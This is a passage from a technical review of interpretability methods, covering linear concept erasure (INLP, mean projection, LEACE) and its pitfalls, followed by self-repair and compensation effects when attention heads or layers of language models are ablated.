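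One such detail is how researchers compute w. They often rescale every number in the activation to the same spread before fitting a probe, then divide each weight by the original spread to convert it back. This gives larger weights to numbers that barely vary, so deleting w may hardly change the activation. In a pretrained Mamba model, activations varied no more along the probe's direction for parity than along a random direction, and deleting that direction reduced performance by 0.02%.

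### Removing directions until no probe works

The repeated removal that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT in amnesic probing is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced it because several directions can each carry part of a concept. Each round trains a new classifier to detect the concept, then projects the activations onto that classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. Researchers then combine the projections into one matrix and apply it while the model runs.

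INLP stops when a classifier can no longer detect the concept, but this doesn't prove the concept is gone, because a classifier trained on other data or in another way might still detect it. INLP can also remove most of a representation, as when Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to hide 41 kinds of grammatical relation.

Jiang repeated the ablations with INLP, removing at most 100 of the 128 directions. The results below show how much of its above-chance accuracy a model lost, averaged over four seeds.

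| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Task loss | Task loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.5) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.5) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.5) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 (0.167) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

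On parity and permutations, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, compared with 0.000 to 0.039 for random directions. So INLP mostly corrected the false negatives. Bracket depth is harder to interpret, because removing 100 random directions also caused a large loss. When Jiang removed only 32 directions, the transformer lost 0.829, compared with 0.038 for random directions.

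Not all of these losses show the effect of removing a concept. The LSTM lost nearly all its accuracy on parity, but a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time. The deletion removed the form of parity that the model could read, as in the single-direction experiments.

The exception among the ten was Mamba on parity. In one of its four runs, INLP removed 23 directions and a new probe then scored 0.514, close to guessing, but the model lost no accuracy. Parity is the answer the model has to give, so it must have survived in some form. The deletion was in the last layer, followed only by a normalisation step and the output layer. Normalisation isn't linear, so it may have recovered something that a linear probe couldn't detect, though this is a guess about a single run. If the concept had been anything other than the answer, the result would have looked like good evidence that the model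 didn't need it.

Concepts were harder to erase from larger models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, and allowed INLP to remove up to 256 directions from their 768-dimensional activations. INLP reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On parity, the two models still lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their above-chance accuracy, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when Jiang removed random directions.

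### Erasing a concept in one step

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the activations have the same average in every class. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score for the class's average activation, and under the usual convex losses, variation around that average can only increase the expected loss. The classifier therefore does no better than it would if every activation were replaced by its class average. If those averages are identical, its output would then be the same for every input, which is a constant guess.

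This explains what went wrong in the two-number example. If y is 1 or −1, the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the direction to remove is (1, 1), not the probe's (1, 0). Mean projection removes the differences between class averages directly. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that one such projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

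LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the class averages with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W whitens the activations, so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula then subtracts the result from x. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance.

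The choice of eraser affects what researchers conclude about the model. Removing part of speech from BERT did the most harm at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran part of Elazar and colleagues' experiment with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. Intact BERT got 94.1% of words right. Each cell below gives its accuracy after they erased the concept, then after they erased the same number of random directions.

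| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the concept in two of the three cases, so those results don't show whether BERT uses the concept. With the other two methods, removing the concept had a clearly different effect from removing random directions every time, but the effect was much smaller than with INLP. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered performance by 21 points with INLP and only 4 with LEACE. After both methods, new linear probes scored close to or below what guessing the most common label would score, so the gap doesn't come from linear information that LEACE missed. INLP may have removed other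 useful information or destroyed nonlinear traces of the concept that LEACE left in place.

Elazar and colleagues designed a second control for this. They attached the correct label to each ablated activation as a vector of 32 numbers and fine-tuned the output layer to use it. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the loss. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' version, accuracy on grammatical relations recovered to 87.1% after INLP and 96.6% after LEACE, which suggests that INLP had removed more than the concept. For coarse part of speech, all three methods recovered to almost 97%, so the control doesn't distinguish between them. The test is also lenient, because the fine-tuned layer might use the label to make up for the loss of something else.

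LEACE's guarantee covers only the activations used to fit it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a new linear probe trained and tested on those same activations has to fail. Its failure is therefore not evidence that the deletion works on other data. Researchers need to test on new data, where errors in the estimated averages can leave some of the concept readable.

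### What linear erasure leaves behind

A concept that no linear probe can detect can still be easy to recover with a nonlinear function. Suppose activations are equally likely to be (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the concept is whether the two signs match. Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. But multiplying the two numbers still recovers the concept, because the product is 1 when the signs match and −1 when they don't.

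Testing with nonlinear probes helps, but it isn't enough either. He and colleagues describe a case with two independent coin flips, W and Z, in which the activation records only whether they differ. No probe can recover Z from this activation alone. But the activation and W together determine Z, and a later layer of a transformer might get W from another token.

Nonlinear erasure methods exist, but Belrose and colleagues note that when a concept is hidden from one kind of nonlinear classifier, another kind can often still detect it. They conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. Jiang found that nonlinear probes improved on linear ones by at most 0.75 points at the layers that mattered most. But Jiang used those probes on intact activations, so the result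 doesn't rule out nonlinear traces after an erasure.

Later layers can also recover a deleted concept. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT and trained probes on the layers after it. When BERT could see the word, erasing from one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 5.7 to 12.7 points, while erasing from a later layer lowered it by 16.6 to 46.4 points. The remaining layers can probably recover the part of speech from the word, which the activation still identifies, and its context. When the word was hidden, erasing at layer 2 left later probes 33 to 42% accurate, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common label.

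To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues erase the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through to the next layer, and fit again. They work in this order because each erasure changes the activations in later layers, so later erasers fitted to the intact model would not match the activations they had to edit.

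The researchers scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, while erasing random directions raised it only to 0.63. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on part of speech.

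The Pythia result is too large for that explanation alone. Predicting each token from its overall frequency, with no knowledge of context or grammar, would have given a loss of 2.66. The scrubbed model did worse, so scrubbing must have harmed something besides its knowledge of part of speech, perhaps by producing activations that later layers couldn't handle. LLaMA's loss stayed below the equivalent figure of 2.90.

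### Deleting more than the concept

A probe may rely on any feature that helps it predict a concept, including features that merely tend to occur with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example.

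Suppose each activation has a task feature followed by a concept feature, and the sign of the concept feature always gives the correct concept label.

| Concept | Activation | After deleting the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Present | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Absent | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Present | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Absent | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe that used only the concept feature would have a margin of 1. Using both features equally, with w = (1, 1)/√2, increases the margin to 1.41, so training finds that probe. Deleting its direction sets the task feature to zero in the first two rows. A model that used only the task feature would now fail on those rows, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using the concept. The concept is also still readable in the last two rows, so the deletion did not fully remove it.

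Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained only on examples in which a concept never varied, so that they would not learn to use it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing the concept should not have affected accuracy, but INLP eventually lowered this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Under amnesic probing, all of these drops would have counted as evidence that the classifiers used the concept.

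Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. On artificial data, its first rounds mixed the concept into the features that the classifier used. The original classifier had ignored the concept, but by the time accuracy began to fall, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points in one setting.

In the example above, using class averages to choose which direction to remove is safer than using a probe. If the four rows are equally common, the averages differ only in the concept feature, and LEACE removes only that feature. But if the first two rows make up 90% of the data, the averages differ by (1.6, 2.4), and the task feature is again part of the direction to remove.

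He and colleagues prove that when a task and a concept are correlated, this conflict is unavoidable for linear erasure. In one of their examples, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and the concept is the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. A linear score that depends only on whether the lung has collapsed therefore has a much higher average for images with a tube. LEACE has to make the two averages equal, so it must either destroy the score or shift it differently for images with and without a tube. Such a shift makes the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In the experiment, tubes remained detectable in this way after LEACE.

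He and colleagues propose equalising the averages separately within each diagnosis instead. This preserved most of the linear diagnostic signal that LEACE had removed. It deliberately leaves in place whatever the diagnosis implies about the tube. For ablation, that seems the better choice when testing whether a model uses the concept beyond the features of its task.

### Testing for both failures

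In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure incomplete and excessive erasure separately. They train one set of probes to guide the deletion and another set, on different data, to validate it. They choose the examples for the validation probes so that the target concept and the other property are uncorrelated. Otherwise, these probes could fail in the way Kumar and colleagues describe.

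An erasure's completeness is 1 if the validation probe for the concept then assigns equal probability to every possible value, and 0 if it still assigns all the probability to one value. With two values, a probability of 0.83 for one of them gives a completeness of about 0.33. Selectivity measures how little the outputs of probes for other properties change, with 1 meaning no change.

Canby and colleagues tested several methods on BERT as it chose singular or plural verbs to match their subjects. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A related method, which uses the same classifiers to switch singular to plural instead of deleting the distinction, scored 1.00 and 0.72. More complete edits generally changed BERT's answers more, so a weak effect on behaviour may be due to an incomplete deletion.

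INLP's low score should be interpreted with care. The validation probes were trained only on normal activations, and no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that the probes may therefore respond unpredictably to activations with the distinction removed. A refitted probe avoids this problem because it is trained on the edited activations. However, it tests whether the information is still there, not whether something trained on normal activations can read it. Both tests are useful because the model's later layers have also been trained only on normal activations.

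Kumar and colleagues' test is the most direct way to check for excessive erasure. Researchers train a classifier that cannot have learned to use the concept, apply the same erasure, and check that its performance doesn't change. They can't redo the training of a finished language model, so they have to measure its performance on unrelated tasks instead. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) did this after using LEACE to erase three concepts from BERT, and 8 of 11 checks passed. In one of the failures, erasing negation reduced accuracy on a reasoning task from 59% to 45.7% at layer 6, even though it slightly improved average performance over the deep layers.

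## What does the rest of a language model do when a part is removed?

Self-repair may keep a model's behaviour almost unchanged even when a deletion removes its whole target and damages nothing else. Researchers first noticed self-repair in 2022, while studying how GPT-2 small handles one kind of sentence.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to ...", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Li and Janson used it to compare ablation methods, and Makelov and colleagues used it to search for illusory directions. A simple way to solve it is to collect the names, discard the one that appears twice, and give the one that remains.

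In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. They identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for this behavior. Some detect that a name has appeared before, and others use this signal to shift attention away from the repeated name. Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head) then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower their scores. Wang and colleagues call these negative name-movers and speculate that they stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

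Wang and colleagues deleted all three of the model's name-movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although one would expect the model to fail without its name-movers.

They then measured again which heads directly affected the logits, and found that heads with little influence before the deletion had become the main contributors. They named eight of these the backup name-movers, using an arbitrary cut-off. Four behave much like the name-movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. The two negative name-movers together counted less against the right answer than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to count in its favour.

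In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with zero ablation on four samples of 96 sentences. Deleting the three name-movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The 11% fall is about twice that in the original study, but the two studies used different replacement values and sentences. The starting value of 0.57 shows that the backups also contribute in the intact model.

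These figures alone don't prove that the backups' rise kept the loss small. To test this, Gong and colleagues deleted the name-movers while freezing the backups at their activity in the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, perhaps because other parts respond when the backups can't. Deleting the backups together with the name-movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Meyes and colleagues found a similar effect when they deleted pairs of units from their digit reader. The backups also responded more strongly as more name-movers were missing, while randomly chosen heads showed no such trend.

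### Deleting whole layers

McGrath and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they made larger deletions, in a larger model and on a different task. They used a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Each factual prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops just before the fact. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should continue with "baseball". They tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

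For each prompt and each layer, they did the following:

1. They ran the intact model and recorded how much each attention layer and each MLP layer added directly to that logit, with the final rescaling of the residual stream held constant.
2. They replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on a different prompt, and let the rest of the model run. They used 15 replacement prompts, because the effect of any one replacement varied a great deal.
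3. They recorded the direct contribution of every later layer again and added up the changes:

compensation = Σ (direct contribution after the deletion − direct contribution before it)

In one example, researchers deleted attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more than in the intact model. The other attention layers hardly changed. This response is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

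Across all the prompts, when a layer in the middle of the network was deleted, the later layers' compensation closely tracked how much that layer had been contributing. The relationship was tightest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in how contributions changed downstream. This percentage measures how predictable the response was. The later layers restored a smaller share, about 70% of the lost score for middle layers. If such a layer had been adding 2.0 to the logit, an ordinary ablation would show a loss of only about 0.6.

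The pattern does not hold in the earliest and last layers. Removing an early layer leaves later layers little direct loss to restore, because early layers add almost nothing directly to the logit. Few layers come after the last ones to compensate for their removal. From layer 14 on, compensation made up for less than the full loss on average, so most of these deletions still had some effect.

DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the only cause of self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2.

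### Taking over and erasing less

A later part can offset a deletion in two quite different ways. It may start to supply what the deleted part used to supply, as attention layer 20 seemed to. Or it may have been cancelling some of the deleted part's contribution all along, and now have less to cancel. McGrath and colleagues describe the difference with two small models in which the output is the sum of an early part and a later part. Here they are with an input of 2:

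| | Early part | Later part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Takeover, early part deleted | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, early part deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deletion has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of zero in both models, so these two measurements can't distinguish them. But the early part produces the whole output in the takeover model, while nothing it adds reaches the output in the erasure model.

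The Chinchilla model showed both. Many of its late MLP layers lower the score of the token the model is about to predict, and they lowered it less when a deletion had already reduced that score. When the deleted layer was early in the network, changes in later attention layers made up more of the response. By layer 22, changes in MLP layers made up more of it, and at layer 23 they made up almost all of it. The study's most striking figure, 92%, therefore comes from a layer where other attention layers did hardly any of the compensating.

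*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that erasure also happens in models with nothing removed. In five of the seven families of open models it examined, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer just before it wrote. The size of this correction depends on how strongly the earlier layer contributed. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

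Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out how much each kind of response contributes on the indirect-object task. They deleted the heads that retrieve the names and divided up the result:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution the deleted heads made to the logit difference, and H is how far the logit difference actually falls. R is the part restored by copy-suppression heads, which, like the negative name-movers, lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. B is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and N is the change due to the final rescaling.

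In GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small, deleting ten heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. Some of the 0.51 may not be takeover, because it also includes the effect of MLP layers erasing less. When Gupta and colleagues deleted many more heads, the model still favoured the right name, although the remaining direct contributions would on average have favoured the wrong one if the rest of the model had not changed in response.

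They also froze the responding heads in Pythia-410M, one of a series of open models built for research:

| What could respond to the deletion | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the calculated loss, D) | 0.797 |
| Everything | −0.067 |
| Everything except the main backup heads | 0.078 |
| Everything except the main backup heads and the copy-suppression heads | 0.728 |

When every part could respond, the model did very slightly better on average after losing these heads. When both groups were frozen, its performance fell nearly as much as the calculation predicted, which is good evidence that the frozen heads were responsible for the compensation. Freezing the backups alone made little difference. Weaker suppression probably accounted for most of the compensation in this model. At a somewhat smaller deletion, with D at 0.5, it made up about 73% of the loss by itself.

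Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that apparent self-repair is generally the release of opposition that existed before the deletion.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both the indirect-object task and the factual prompts are narrow, and deleting a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore deleted one attention head at a time while models read ordinary text. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from The Pile, the collection of text that the model had learned from. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and followed the logit of the correct next token. They define self-repair as

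self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the total effect of the deletion on that logit and ΔDE is the change in what the head itself adds to it, which is the direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For a head that adds 0.5, the formula gives the following readings:

| Δlogit | Self-repair | What it suggests |
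|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later parts that relied on the head now do worse |
| −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full compensation |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |

The value is a net figure, so a head can score zero even if deleting it disrupts one later part and activates another, because the two effects can cancel out. A head also scores zero if no later part responds to its deletion.

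Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, and so did heads in models of other sizes and families, including GPT-2 and Llama. Because a typical head matters on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda also looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most, and found self-repair there too. The repair was usually incomplete, so deleting a head still lowered the logit slightly but noticeably.

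Self-repair varies widely around these averages. For the same head in Pythia-410M, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another, in which case the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head. For some heads, the size of the direct contribution barely predicted the effect of deletion. One of these, in layer 20, made substantial direct contributions, and Rushing and Nanda think the model may restore them almost completely. They had expected single heads to give cleaner results than whole layers, but the results were no cleaner. An average such as "later layers restore 70% of the loss" therefore can't be used to correct an individual measurement.

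Rushing and Nanda also point out that the backup name-movers of GPT-2 small sometimes move names on ordinary text when no part of the model has been removed. "Backup" therefore describes how these heads behave on one task, and they may be the main heads for another.

### Compensation from rescaling

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also seemed to undergo self-repair, which is odd because no attention head or MLP layer comes after them. (In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel.) The only later step that could compensate is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length.

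Suppose that deleting a head changes this number from S to S′. The contributions that remain are the same as before, but the model now divides them by S′, so the new logit is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE). Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the logit was 10, the head was adding 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling hides almost two-fifths of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, which is much larger than the head's contribution.

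S usually shrinks after a deletion because a head that supports the right token tends to write in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. S shrank on 91% of those tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. With another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been adding to it. This kind of compensation comes from arithmetic, without another part taking over the head's function.

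Across many layers, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Other measurements point to a smaller role for rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, it supplied about 14% of the repair after ten heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization constant in GPT-2 small, the backups kept about 80% of the importance they had gained. In four models that judge whether statements are true, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling. These percentages measure slightly different things, but on these tasks most of the compensation came from elsewhere. Rescaling probably matters most for heads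 near the end of a network, where little else can respond.

### A few neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda also looked inside the MLP layers that erase part of a head's output. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7x. Deleting the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the formula counts the other 0.7x as self-repair. They call this anti-erasure.

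In Pythia-160M, researchers deleted an attention head just before the final MLP layer and, for each token, found the neuron that offset the most of the head's lost contribution. Most of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the deletion, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised that score. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the strongest neuron offset at least 10% of a deleted head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined.

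The strongest neurons varied from token to token. For the head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined. The strongest neurons are also only part of the explanation. The researchers suspect that around 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly in both directions and largely cancel one another out.

### What a small drop can still show

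The name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M add about 0.8 to the logit difference in the intact model, but someone who looked only at the total effect would conclude that they don't matter or even slightly hinder the model. McGrath and colleagues warn against this mistake.

A small drop in performance is better evidence that a part isn't necessary, but only while the rest of the model is intact. GPT-2 small can still name the recipient without its three name-mover heads, but it does much worse if it also loses the backup heads.

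When later layers cancel most of what a part adds, the direct effect exaggerates how much the part matters to the final answer, and the small total effect is more accurate. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility for an output belongs to the part that produces it in the intact model or to the parts that would produce it if that part were removed. Freezing the parts that respond to a removal helps distinguish takeover from erasure, but it can also put the model in a state that no natural input produces.

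Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that compensation will interfere with finding circuits, the sets of parts that carry out a task. Researchers looking for a circuit need to know which parts matter, not the exact size of each effect. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out when compensation hides some of their effect. The risk is greater for borderline parts, because the amount of compensation varies from part to part, and for narrow tasks, where compensation can be complete. But McGrath and colleagues suggest that the more important a part is, the more likely the network is to withstand its loss. If so, ablation would be least reliable for the parts researchers most want to find.

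The rest of a model can also partly offset damage to a part that hasn't been removed. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

A restored answer doesn't mean that the model has recovered everything the deleted part supplied. Most of these studies measure compensation by the score of one token or the difference between the scores of two. A head may also write information that later layers use for something else, and McGrath and colleagues note that their experiments can't show whether the compensating layers replace that information too.

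A circuit that reproduces the intact model's behaviour may also fail to predict how the model responds to damage. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, which include the backups, gave 87% of the full model's logit difference when the researchers deleted all the other heads. They then deleted further heads from both the circuit and the full model. Deleting heads at random caused similar losses in both. But when they searched for the deletions that would separate the two most, they found sets of heads that left a gap of up to 3.09 logits, almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56.

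## Why do other parts compensate, and do larger models compensate more?

A language model never loses an attention head or a layer in normal use, so McGrath and colleagues point out that the capacity to compensate for such a loss looks like a waste of parameters. Either training involves such losses, or compensation is a side effect of something the model does anyway.

### Damage during training

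Dropout can't be the general explanation for compensation, since the Chinchilla and Pythia models were trained without it and still compensate. It may still strengthen compensation in models that were trained with it, such as GPT-2, because it trains a model to work with parts missing. Testing this would require training the same model with and without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may cause damage. If a weight update occasionally breaks a part, a network that can work without that part will lose less performance, and training will favour such networks. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

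The nearest evidence concerns damaged inputs. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models saw only clean sequences in training. They could still continue a sequence correctly about half the time when 40% of its numbers were corrupt, and further training on corrupted sequences raised that level to 90%. So a model can tolerate a disturbance it never saw in training, and training on that disturbance makes it more tolerant. This is only weak evidence about natural dropout, because the remaining numbers in a corrupted sequence still follow the pattern, and updates may have broken parts of these models during training too.

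### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a more concrete explanation, based on head 10.7, one of the two negative name-movers in GPT-2 small. On ordinary web text, this head lowers the scores of words that the model is about to repeat, not just names. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because that word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

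Much of this is visible in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 95.7%, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except these two behaviors, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

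A head like this produces self-repair without having any special mechanism for handling damage. If researchers delete the heads that copy a name, the model predicts the name less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses it less, which offsets some of the loss. Training can produce such a head without any ablation because the head improves predictions on ordinary text. It is still unclear why it improves them. The head may correct for naive copying by earlier layers, or it may keep the model from being overconfident.

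Copy suppression explains only part of the compensation. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the name-movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change in what later heads contributed. Backup name-movers also compensate, but they raise the score of whatever name they attend to, whereas the negative heads lower it. When the name-movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backups attend to it less. Deleting the name-movers therefore makes the negative heads lower the right answer's score less and the backups raise it more.

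The backups don't seem to respond to the model's current prediction. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name-movers' output that directly raises the right name's score, and most backups changed little, so something else in that output must suppress them.

### Iterative inference

Later heads may compensate because ablation removes a signal that the task is already done. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the answer represented in the residual stream. Several heads in different layers could then perform the same task. The earliest head to detect a name that needs copying would copy it and signal that the task is complete. If researchers delete that head, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name.

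Two experiments support this. In the first, backup heads began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name-mover heads read. In the second, some heads did less when their own output was already in the stream. In GPT-2 Medium, adding three times the output of head 21.1 to the stream before that head reduced its direct effect.

However, other heads do more when given their own output, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why. Rushing and Nanda note that some heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, including induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. They suggest that such tasks may be too basic, and others too complex, for several layers to share.

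An experiment on the Pythia models is evidence against the idea that backup heads compensate when they stop receiving a signal directly from the name-retrieving heads. Gupta and colleagues hid the name-retrieving heads' output from the backup heads but let every other part of the model receive it. On average, the backup heads' contribution stayed the same or fell slightly. They compensated only when the whole network lost that output, so any such signal must reach them through other parts of the model.

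### An ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later parts of a network respond to a signal all the time, in proportion to its strength. On their account, compensation isn't a reaction to damage, and deleting the signal only reveals what these parts do when it is weak. They tested this by varying the signal's strength instead of just deleting it.

Ahmad and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether a statement was true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the core.

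Suppose a core neuron has activity a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint, (a + a′)/2, and let Δ be the difference, a′ − a. Replacing the neuron's activity with a value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose measures how much of the true-or-false signal the neuron still carries. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when the neuron takes its partner's value. If the neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the common replacements give these doses:

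| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activity below its value for either statement, so later layers receive what looks like strong evidence of falsehood. This reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, instead of removing it.

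Mean ablation removes the signal exactly only when the pair is centred on the mean. If the activities were 5.5 and 4.5, a replacement of 4 would give a dose of −2 on the true statement. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that mean-ablating two of the name-movers gave a median dose close to 0, but for one of them, head 9.6, the dose fell outside −1 to 1 on 40% of sentence pairs. The same ablation gives a different dose on each prompt, which could help explain why Rushing and Nanda found self-repair so noisy.

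### Counterweights

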